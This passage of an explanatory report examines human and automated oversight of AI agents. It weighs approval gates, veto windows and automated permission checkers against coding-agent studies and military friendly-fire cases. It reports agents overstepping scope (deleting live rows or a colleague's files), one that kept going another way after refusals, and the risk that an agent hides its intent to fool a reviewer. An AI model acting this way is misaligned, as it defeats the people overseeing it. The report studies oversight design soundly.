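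Databases don't fail often, so the shop would have to replay old failures and record what the agent proposes. Those tests may miss the situations that matter. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) argue that thoroughly testing agents that work in many steps is too expensive for most organisations. A new version of the agent's model also makes the old record less relevant.

An average can mislead as well, because some proposals are much more doubtful than others. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records. They looked for the rule that sent the fewest answers to a clinician while still reaching a target reliability, then checked it on cases they hadn't used to choose it. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To reach 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of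 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. That target is far too low for a database switch, but the result shows that two agents with almost the same *p* can need very different amounts of oversight.

Suppose the shop can separate its proposals into 80% with a 1% chance of being wrong and 20% with a 21% chance, so the average is still 5%. If the agent asks only about the riskier 20%, the expected cost is $6,560 per switch, compared with $10,000 for never asking and $12,000 for always asking. The saving disappears if the agent is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

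The loss is just as uncertain. If nine wrong switches in ten cost $20,000 and the tenth costs $1.82 million, the average is $200,000, but a record of three mistakes will probably contain only $20,000 ones. A shop that couldn't survive a $1.82 million loss also shouldn't decide by averages. Chatrath and colleagues allow for this with an optional second condition that limits severe losses. The remaining inputs are equally uncertain. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) says that older models of when to transfer control must now allow for uncertainty about what tools will do, what can be reversed and whether a person is available.

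The shop can try the highest and lowest plausible values of *p* and see whether the choice changes. It does when *L* is $200,000, but when *L* is $40,000, acting alone is cheaper than a three-minute review unless the agent is wrong more than a third of the time, so the shop hardly needs to know *p*. Making an action recoverable is therefore especially valuable with a new agent, whose *p* is still uncertain.

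Where the choice does change, it is safer to start with prior approval, plus a holding action if the matter is urgent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. A good record can change the form of control, but not the harm grade. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* adds that greater autonomy shouldn't replace the limits a user has chosen.

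### From grade to form of control

The table gives starting points for the shop. It includes renting storage as an extra example because none of the four original actions suits a plain veto window.

| Grade | Form of control | If nobody answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High harm, permanent, window of days | Approval gate | Hold | Delete old backups |
| Medium harm, reversible, window of hours, someone watching | Veto window | Act | Rent more storage |
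| Low harm, reversible, window of minutes | Act at once, with later review and a limit on how often | Act | Restart a server |
| Medium harm, reversible if someone notices soon, window too short for approval | Holding action that expires, with later review within ten minutes | Let it expire, or renew it a set number of times | Block traffic in a suspected attack |
| Limited harm, partly permanent, window of minutes | Act within a fixed limit, with later review | Act | Switch to a standby copy less than two minutes behind |
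| High harm, partly permanent, window of minutes | Holding action, then approval gate | Keep holding and call someone else | Switch to a standby copy further behind |
| High harm, permanent, window too short for any review | Ban, with a holding action prepared in advance | Take the holding action | Any ungraded command in an emergency |

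## Write approval requests that a person can judge in the time given

An approval gate on the database switch protects the shop only if the engineer can tell a wrong switch from a right one in about two minutes. Whether the engineer can do so depends partly on what the request shows and how many requests came before it. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, whose users answer approval requests all day.

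Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These prompts usually concern a single action, but when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

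### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

We can't infer much about the catch rate from any approval rate, including this 97%. To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

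Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Having a person review the commands that the automated check allowed would have helped very little, because the testers refused only six of those 116 commands.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

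### How far to trust the company's figures

Anthropic was assessing its own product, and both comparisons have weaknesses. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing that they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through more prompts may have been fast clickers who were careless from the start. The study didn't compare time limits, so it can't show what a two-minute deadline would do.

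The comparison of real sessions is weaker because users chose their own mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode causes harm overall.

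The closest independent test with human participants found a much higher catch rate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading recent bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these out-of-scope actions, although they spent only about eight seconds on each request.

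*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested different ways of presenting a request to 80 volunteers. The table includes the plainest version and the most effective one.

| Study | What the person saw | How common bad requests were | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code's usual permission prompt | One per session | 13.6% |
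| Hossain and colleagues | A short description of the action | Half | 45% |
| Yan | A plain-language description with the data, recipient or amount | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The action's overall effect, with the user's original instruction and linked evidence | Half | 75.8% |

The studies differ in their participants and in how obvious the mistakes were, so wording alone can't explain the range. Bad requests were also far more common in the two independent studies than they would be at work. But 13.6% is not a fixed limit on what people can catch.

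### How an automated first reviewer works

Claude Code now starts in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version, which allows reading, searching and changes to files inside the project without a check. The user can inspect and reverse those file changes later. A separate AI model checks almost everything else, including shell commands.

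That model first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons through the same information before making a final decision. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also increased the miss rate on real cases in which an agent had gone too far, from 6.6% to 17%.

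The checker compares the agent's action with what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the checker blocked the agent from using a role with full administrative control. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

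OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox, and the reviewing agent approves 713 of the other 720. Of the seven refusals, four lead to a safer alternative and three reach the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

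An automated check can also work when decisions must be made too fast for a person. Hossain and colleagues built one that tracks where each file came from and compares the pending action with the user's instructions. It added a median of 24 milliseconds per check, while their volunteers took a median of 33 seconds with the most effective approval request. In simulated tasks designed to lead two agents astray, the check cut harmful runs from 52 to 6 of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 of 120 for the other. With the check, each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

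### What the automated reviewer misses

Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up" work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history.

Independent tests on vaguer instructions found far more misses. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate well above 17%, partly because the agent could cause harm through file edits that never reached the checker. A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on server and software tasks. Their checkers approved 54%,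 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised, and stronger models didn't reliably lower these rates.

The user's instructions caused most of these errors. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the information the agent had found. One user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's. When Yang and colleagues added the missing limits to the requests, the miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

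The added limits came from the benchmark's answers, so a shop's instructions will be less exact. Even so, adding limits is probably the easiest improvement to make. If the instruction is "Delete backups of the product catalogue that are more than 90 days old" rather than "free up some space", both the agent and the checker know what should be deleted.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals but points out that it would still have allowed 11% of dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation that it resists malicious instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not guarantee security, and that an agent hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

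### When the checker should hand over to a person

Claude Code returns to manual approval after the checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This stops an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions, but not a single serious action that the checker wrongly allows. The shop should therefore decide by grade which actions go to a person. A switch to a standby copy that is far behind should always go to the engineer, however confident the checker is.

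Some of Anthropic's customers already make exceptions of this kind. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode and checks every action by hand when working on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

Missing evidence is another reason to hand a case to a person. The checker by Hossain and colleagues returns a separate verdict, "unknown", when its records are incomplete. They suggest sending these cases to a person and saying what is missing. If the shop's checker can't read the standby copy's delay, for example, the engineer may be able to find it elsewhere.

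However, handing a decision to a person is not a safeguard in itself. Another group in Yan's study set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond its task, they approved 133 of 199. If the shop already knows that it would refuse an action, it should forbid that action in advance.

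It is also unclear whether people judge better when a checker removes the routine requests. In a third group, an AI model cleared eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants in this group blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the people who saw every request. The benefit might appear only in longer sessions, where Anthropic's testers did worst and Turan's simulated reviewer tires. There is fairly strong evidence that an automated checker catches more mistakes than people who click through prompts, but only weak evidence that people pay more attention to the requests it leaves them.

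### Ask about plans, and separate grave steps from trivial ones

People refused 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, which suggests that they engage more with plans. It doesn't show that they catch more mistakes, since they may refuse a safe plan when they prefer another approach. Plans also tend to come with more information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line. The case for asking about plans is therefore plausible but only moderately supported.

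Plans also help with urgent decisions because people can review them early. The shop's engineers can agree beforehand how the agent should respond to a failing database, including which orders to store and whom to call. They can't know how far behind the standby copy will be, so the plan should require the agent to get approval before switching to the copy if it is further behind than the limit.

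A request should never combine a serious step with trivial ones. A person who must give one answer to ten items will tend to judge them by the first few, and the danger grows as the list gets longer. In one case, a securities trader clicked past 711 warnings. None of the experiments cited here compared bundled requests with separate ones, so this rule is based mostly on reasoning and incidents.

It can be hard to recognise when one request bundles several actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 incident reports, gives the example of a command that runs a set-up script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it approves everything in the script. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the incidents. In 80, the user had allowed every action to run without a prompt.

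Steps that produce a single effect, such as taking the database offline and bringing up the copy, still belong in one request. Clearing old log files has a separate effect, so it should have its own request, or none.

### Put the effect, the scope and the way back first

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives the best evidence on what a request should contain. In one of their cases, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a report it built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the file name both look fine, so a person can spot the problem only by connecting the request to earlier steps.

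Four groups each judged requests written in a different form. The third and fourth groups saw the same facts, but the fourth group's requests linked those facts and stated their combined effect in one place.

| What the request showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact command details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
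| Those details, the original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The final drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from a fall of 19.7 percentage points to a rise of 3.8. Stating the effect also didn't help when a violation depended on several linked steps.

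The extra 17 seconds would be worth it for the database switch. Suppose the shop's engineers improved as much as the volunteers did between the first and last versions. With a 5% chance of a wrong switch and the same costs as before, the better request would prevent about $3,100 of losses per proposal. The longer review would cost about $560, and the additional wrongful refusals would cost about $550.

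Yang and colleagues provide good evidence for stating the scope, although they tested automated checkers rather than people. There is less evidence for explaining how to undo an action. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether and how the user can undo it, because the practitioners they interviewed already consider this when deciding, but they didn't test such a prompt. None of these experiments isolated the effect of the order of the items, but order matters if people skim. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they skim them.

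Showing the time left has the weakest support. It should help an engineer decide whether to open another graph, but a clock can also lead people to follow more bad advice, as the timer did in the alien experiment. The shop should therefore show only real deadlines, explain the reason for them, and say what will happen if nobody answers. A clock time such as 14:40 may be less distracting than a countdown in seconds, though this also needs testing. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown with a cancel button, which amounts to a veto window.

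### A bad and a good request for the database switch

Suppose the main database fails at 14:20 and the standby copy is 20 minutes behind. The agent has already started the holding action and is storing new orders. A bad request might look like this:

> **Recovery steps ready**
>
> The database is not responding. Four standard steps will safely restore service: clear temporary files, rotate logs, restart the reporting job, promote standby-2.
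>
> [Approve all] [Always allow] [Deny]

The switch, "Promote standby-2", comes after three harmless chores. The word "safely" is the agent's judgment, and the message doesn't mention lost orders. "Always allow" would also authorise the next switch, when the copy might be hours behind.

A better request uses figures from the shop's monitoring system:

> **The customer database has failed. Switch to the standby copy or keep storing orders?**
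>
> - **Effect of switching:** Normal ordering resumes within a minute. About 400 paid orders from 14:00 to 14:20 disappear from the shop's records.
> - **Scope:** The customer database only.
> - **Way back:** Uncertain. The missing orders exist only on the failed disks.
> - **Time left:** Until 14:40, when the order queue will be full. Waiting costs about $500 a minute.
> - **Not known:** Whether the main database will recover by itself.
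> - **If nobody answers by 14:26:** The agent keeps storing orders and calls the second engineer.
>
> [Switch] [Keep storing orders] [Don't replace the database by any method]

The engineer can read this in about half a minute and open the graph behind each figure. The agent's recommendation appears only after the engineer has chosen a first answer. That adds some time, but the holding action has provided enough for it.

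The third button addresses a problem one of Salerno's interviewees described. After he refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on in another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still staying within his limits. The engineer therefore needs separate ways to refuse one command and to rule out a whole approach.

An approval should also cover only what the engineer saw. If the agent then chooses a different standby copy, the software should cancel the approval and send a new request.

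The traffic block needs a much shorter message that gives only the recommendation, the share of real customers the block may shut out, and when the block will expire.

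## Supervise fast systems with a veto: the military record

Even a well-written request takes time to read. Crews defending ships and bases against missiles may not have time to read one for every target, so armed forces let some weapons fire unless an operator stops them. Official inquiries into the shooting down of an airliner in 1988 and two allied jets in 2003 give some idea of what a crew can check in a few minutes or less.

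### Consent for each target, or only a veto

Researchers who study operators call an approval gate "management by consent" and a veto "management by exception". The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) makes a similar distinction. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but the operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

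Air and missile defence moved towards the veto because many targets can arrive at once. Suppose 12 missiles will reach a base within two minutes. An operator who has to approve each shot has ten seconds per missile, and any missile they don't get to in time gets through. With a veto, the system fires at all 12 unless the operator stops it, so the operator only has to act when a target looks wrong.

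But the operator still has to check all 12 to find that target, again with ten seconds for each. A veto keeps a slow answer from letting a missile through, but it doesn't give the operator more time to judge.

A shortage of people is another reason to use a veto. A typical strike by one small Ukrainian or Russian drone takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack, according to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington research centre CSIS. CSIS expects people to move back from the fighting, first to control systems remotely and eventually to supervise systems that act by themselves.

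### Seven minutes on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The captain, Will Rogers, gave the order to fire, so this was a decision by consent.

The timeline below combines the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) with the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. Times are approximate, in minutes and seconds after take-off.

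| Time | The airliner | The control room |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Leaves Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield | The crew is already fighting Iranian gunboats |
| Soon after | Sends the identification signal that airliners use | An operator picks up a military signal and announces an F-14 |
| After 2:00 | Flies towards the ship and doesn't answer radio warnings | The captain learns of the aircraft, with less than five minutes to decide |
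| 6:45 | Is climbing | The captain's figures for range and altitude are still correct |
| 6:45 to 7:05 | Is still climbing | An operator reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 7:05 | Is above 13,000 feet | The captain orders the crew to fire |

The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the flight correctly, and it was not designed to identify aircraft types. The investigators never fully explained why the operator reported a descent. Three other people in the room supported the report but may not have reached that conclusion independently.

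Two altitude readings a few seconds apart would have shown the crew that the airliner was climbing. They could also have rechecked the military signal. It may have come from another aircraft, because the operator had aimed the equipment that reads these signals at the airfield, and it didn't follow the airliner unless someone moved it by hand. The USS Sides, a nearby ship under Rogers's tactical command, was a third source, but its crew judged the aircraft non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired.

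Other checks would have been less useful. The flight was 27 minutes behind schedule, so checking a timetable might have made it look more suspicious. Its position in an air corridor proved little because corridors covered more than half of the Gulf.

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the investigation and defended the captain. He considered the errors one at a time and concluded that none was critical. For example, an attacking aircraft could have sent a civilian signal, and one climbing at that height could still have attacked.

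Crowe may be right about each error separately, but the wrong identification and the wrong altitude both pointed to an attack, so together they made the evidence for one look stronger than it was. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe had at first told the public the plane was diving outside its air corridor, whereas the investigation found that it was climbing inside it.

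Before anyone mentioned an F-14, the crew's system had labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile". Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to connect it with the gunboats until someone proved otherwise, and that the proof never came. The captain had to consent before the ship could fire, but the label meant that missing information counted in favour of firing.

The shop's equivalent would be an agent that labels a flood of requests an attack before it has evidence. An engineer would then have to prove that the visitors were customers, and might not have time.

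### The Patriot batteries in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down two coalition aircraft. A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March when a battery classified it as an anti-radar missile. Both crew members died. On 2 April, a Patriot unit mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence published its findings on the first loss in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They checked for the aircraft's identification signal and received none, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but if it had been a missile, waiting could have killed them.

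The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined the wider causes and found that the electronic identification system had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot batteries also received little information from other air-defence systems. Some had only a weak connection to their own battalion headquarters, so a crew with a minute to decide might be unable to consult anyone.

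The Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of fighting, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew 41,000 missions. The board put the ratio at roughly 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

With so many friendly aircraft, even very rare errors matter. If a system recognises every enemy missile and mistakes a share *f* of friendly flights for missiles, then

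share of its targets that are friendly = (*f* × friendly flights) ÷ (*f* × friendly flights + enemy missiles).

If the system misclassified one flight in 10,000, it would target about four friendly aircraft along with the nine missiles, so 31% of its targets would be friendly. To keep that share below 1%, it could misclassify no more than one flight in about 450,000.

The two losses amount to one in 20,500 flights. Yet they made up 18% of Patriot engagements, according to a review by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. An operator who heard that the system was wrong on so few flights could easily underestimate how often it was wrong when it proposed to fire.

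The board recommended more operator control, better identification, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor limits a battery's autonomy by restricting where it may fire, and it works even when the crew has no time to think. The shop could likewise exempt its payment company's addresses from any traffic block.

### Machine, display, training and clock

The two cases had different mixtures of errors.

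| Source of error | Vincennes | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The recorded flight data were accurate | The software classified aircraft as missiles, and electronic identification often failed |
| Display | The main screen didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing, and the captain had to look between displays | The displays were a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft |
| Training and procedure | Nobody confirmed the altitude report before it reached the captain | Operators learned to trust the software and lost practice at following aircraft |
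| Clock | Less than five minutes in all, and 20 to 30 seconds after the wrong altitude report | About one minute for the Tornado |

On the Vincennes, accurate data were available, but the captain didn't get them in a usable form. Crowe recommended separating crucial information from the rest and showing on the main screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the investigation also faulted an officer for failing to verify the information he passed to the captain.

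A better screen would have helped the Patriot crews less, because the classification was wrong. Their training also made the mistake harder to notice. For 12 years, the Army had trained Patriot officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

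A longer decision window would probably have helped in both cases, but most where the crew could use the time to get new evidence, such as a second altitude reading or a change in the flight path. A crew that spent an extra minute looking at the same wrong label might only have become more confident in it.

### How far hurry explains automation bias

The FDA's claim that urgency increases automation bias is based on Cummings's *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). Cummings argues that people who receive a computer's solution tend to ignore contradictory information or fail to look for it, and that this can get worse when time is short. The paper mainly discusses automation in aviation and military command, drawing on earlier research. It isn't a controlled comparison of short and long deadlines.

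Skitka gave the students the same amount of time whether or not they had an automated aid, so that experiment can't show the effect of a tighter deadline either.

Cummings later worked on an experiment that did change the deadline. In Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues' *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, participants matched missiles to missions using an automated planner, and the time requirements changed towards the end. The researchers were testing the hypothesis that people rely more on the planner under time pressure, which suggests that the 2004 paper had not settled the question.

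The newer experiments with students' grades and tissue images support the FDA's claim better, though time pressure made the pathologists rely on the advice only slightly more. The general claim is therefore plausible. The evidence for it is moderate when people see the advice first and weaker when they have already formed their own answer.

Knowledge of AI may matter as much as the deadline. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) describes an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from either a human or an AI, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most.

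The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and they gave answers instead of vetoing actions. Still, the pattern suggests a risk in brief training. A one-hour introduction to the shop's agent might teach engineers enough to trust it but not how it fails.

### What the Pentagon's directive allows

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every target. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces start using them.

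Some defensive weapons are exempt from this senior review. One exemption covers operator-supervised systems that protect bases with personnel, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by intercepting attacks that are time-critical or involve large numbers of weapons. Another covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles on deployment. Both apply only to systems that select equipment, such as missiles, rather than people as targets.

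Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and trained operators. Their screens must clearly show what the system is doing, what the operator has to do and how to switch functions on and off. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get the operator's input before continuing.

The directive sets no minimum time for an operator to veto an attack. It allows looser supervision when time is shortest, and relies on testing and limits on targets to make up for that. But those limits depend on correct identification. A rule that the Patriot could fire only at missiles wouldn't have saved the Tornado, because the system had already classified the aircraft as a missile.

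The version from 25 January 2023 was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the new version was due by early September. There was no public sign of the update by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

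CSIS wants the update to cover software that chooses targets and directs other weapons, as well as the weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions, because people often confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't apply even to a military agent that blocked network traffic.

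### Twenty seconds for each target in Gaza

Approval can also become very brief when no missile is approaching. In April 2024, Abraham's *Lavender*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, reported claims by six Israeli intelligence officers that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants for bombing during the war in Gaza. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing but a "stamp of approval".

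According to the investigation, reviewers mainly checked that the target was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. That check could catch the system confusing a man with a woman, but not a militant with another man who had a similar name or pattern of phone calls.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the conditions of international law and further military restrictions.

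The two accounts conflict over what the system did. Their descriptions of human review are easier to reconcile, because the officers described what they did in practice and the military described its rules. Interviews with six anonymous officers aren't enough to establish how long reviews usually took, and the military's statement doesn't show whether analysts followed the rules. Records of review times and of how often analysts rejected a target would be much better evidence, but the military doesn't appear to have published any.

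Newer sources raise the same concern. At a congressional hearing in September, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* uses a fictional strike, based on technology in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, to argue that oversight is steadily disappearing as militaries automate more steps. Neither source is a substitute for measuring how long reviewers take and what they catch.

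If the 20-second figure is accurate, the deadline was mostly self-imposed. The chance to strike someone may last only minutes, but analysts can check days earlier whether that person is a militant. One of the officers said he handled dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, checking 60 targets takes 20 minutes. Spending ten minutes on each would take ten hours, which is too much for one analyst but manageable for a team.

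Under the American definitions, software that suggests targets for a person to approve is semi-autonomous, and the definition sets no minimum time for the person's review. The label "human approval" could therefore cover both the 20-second check and the ten-minute one.

### Is a veto of a few seconds meaningful control?

Campaigners and diplomats use the phrase "meaningful human control" to mean that people must have real influence over the use of force, but there is no agreed test for it. The disagreement is partly about when people exercise that influence.

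Supporters of a short veto argue that most of the human judgment comes earlier. A commander decides where a defensive system operates, when to switch it on and which kinds of target it may engage. Engineers test the system, and lawyers review it. In the last few seconds, the operator only needs to notice that something has gone wrong. If a ship is under missile attack, taking longer over each decision could lose the ship and the people aboard.

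Critics reply that earlier decisions can't take account of a particular target, such as an aircraft that turns for home at the wrong moment. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, lists automation bias and accountability among the ethical problems that designers of military decision aids must consider. An operator with ten seconds to object may take the blame for a decision that the software has effectively made.

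A drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows what can happen when no one can call off an attack at a late stage. Russia had trained the drones to attack fuel canisters, and their operators could no longer control them. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that one drone miscalculated its path and killed three people who were running for shelter. Moffett adds that the United Nations and the Red Cross had warned that the world was close to letting machines target people autonomously.

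Both sides are partly right, because a short veto can prevent some errors but not others. An operator with ten seconds can stop a system that is obviously malfunctioning or firing in the wrong direction, but probably can't tell a friendly aircraft from a missile if the screen shows a missile and nobody answers the radio. In that case, people can only exercise meaningful control by deciding in advance where and at what the system may fire.

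A short veto window is thus much harder to justify for selecting people as targets than for intercepting incoming missiles. Missiles are usually unmistakable, and hesitation can kill the crew, but deciding whether someone is a lawful target takes evidence and context that nobody can weigh in ten seconds.

### When a veto window works for an AI agent

The shop's agent isn't a weapon, but its engineers also have to decide whether to stop a fast system on little evidence. The shop needs to consider four conditions besides the cost of a veto window, which it has already estimated.

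The engineer has to be trained to recognize the agent's mistakes as well as understand its alarms. Training for the traffic block should include sales that resemble attacks, in realistic proportions, because an engineer who practises only on real attacks may learn to expect one every time. The engineer should also handle some cases without the agent to stay skilled at reading the traffic. CSET recommends setting qualification standards for how well users understand a system, and the shop could require engineers to pass a test of that understanding before they supervise the agent with a veto.

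The stop control should show which action it stops, work with one press and confirm that the action has stopped. It must also cancel any commands the agent has already sent to other programs. If the only control switches off the whole agent, an engineer may hesitate to use it during an outage because it would also stop the agent's useful work.

**A safe state after stopping.** Rogers could have held his fire, but that would have put his ship in danger if the aircraft had been an attacker. When the shop's agent tries to rent more storage, a veto is safer because it leaves everything as it was, and the engineer can approve the rental later.

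Stopping the database switch halfway is more dangerous. If the standby copy has started accepting orders while the old database is still running, the two may record different orders for the same stock, so the veto window must end before the first step that is hard to undo. After that, it may be safest to finish the switch or follow a tested procedure for going back.

**Enough time.** A veto works only if

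time to notice + time to judge + time for the stop to take effect ≤ veto window.

Suppose an engineer needs three seconds to notice a message and the stop takes two seconds to take effect. A ten-second window then leaves five seconds for judgment. Rastogi's participants missed about half of the AI's wrong predictions even with ten seconds for each one. A 60-second window would leave the engineer 55 seconds, which might be enough to compare the addresses in a flood of requests with those of recent customers.

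The shop should measure the catch rate in that remaining time, not in the whole window. A longer window will also help little if the agent supplies all the evidence on the screen.

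## Route urgent cases to someone who can answer in time

A veto or an approval works only if the message reaches someone who is free to deal with it. Hospitals have years of experience with this problem. Their software monitors patients' records for signs of trouble, and each warning goes to a nurse, a doctor or a specialist who may be busy with another patient. Hospitals differ in whom they send the warnings to, so their results can be compared.

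### An alert that staff have learned to ignore

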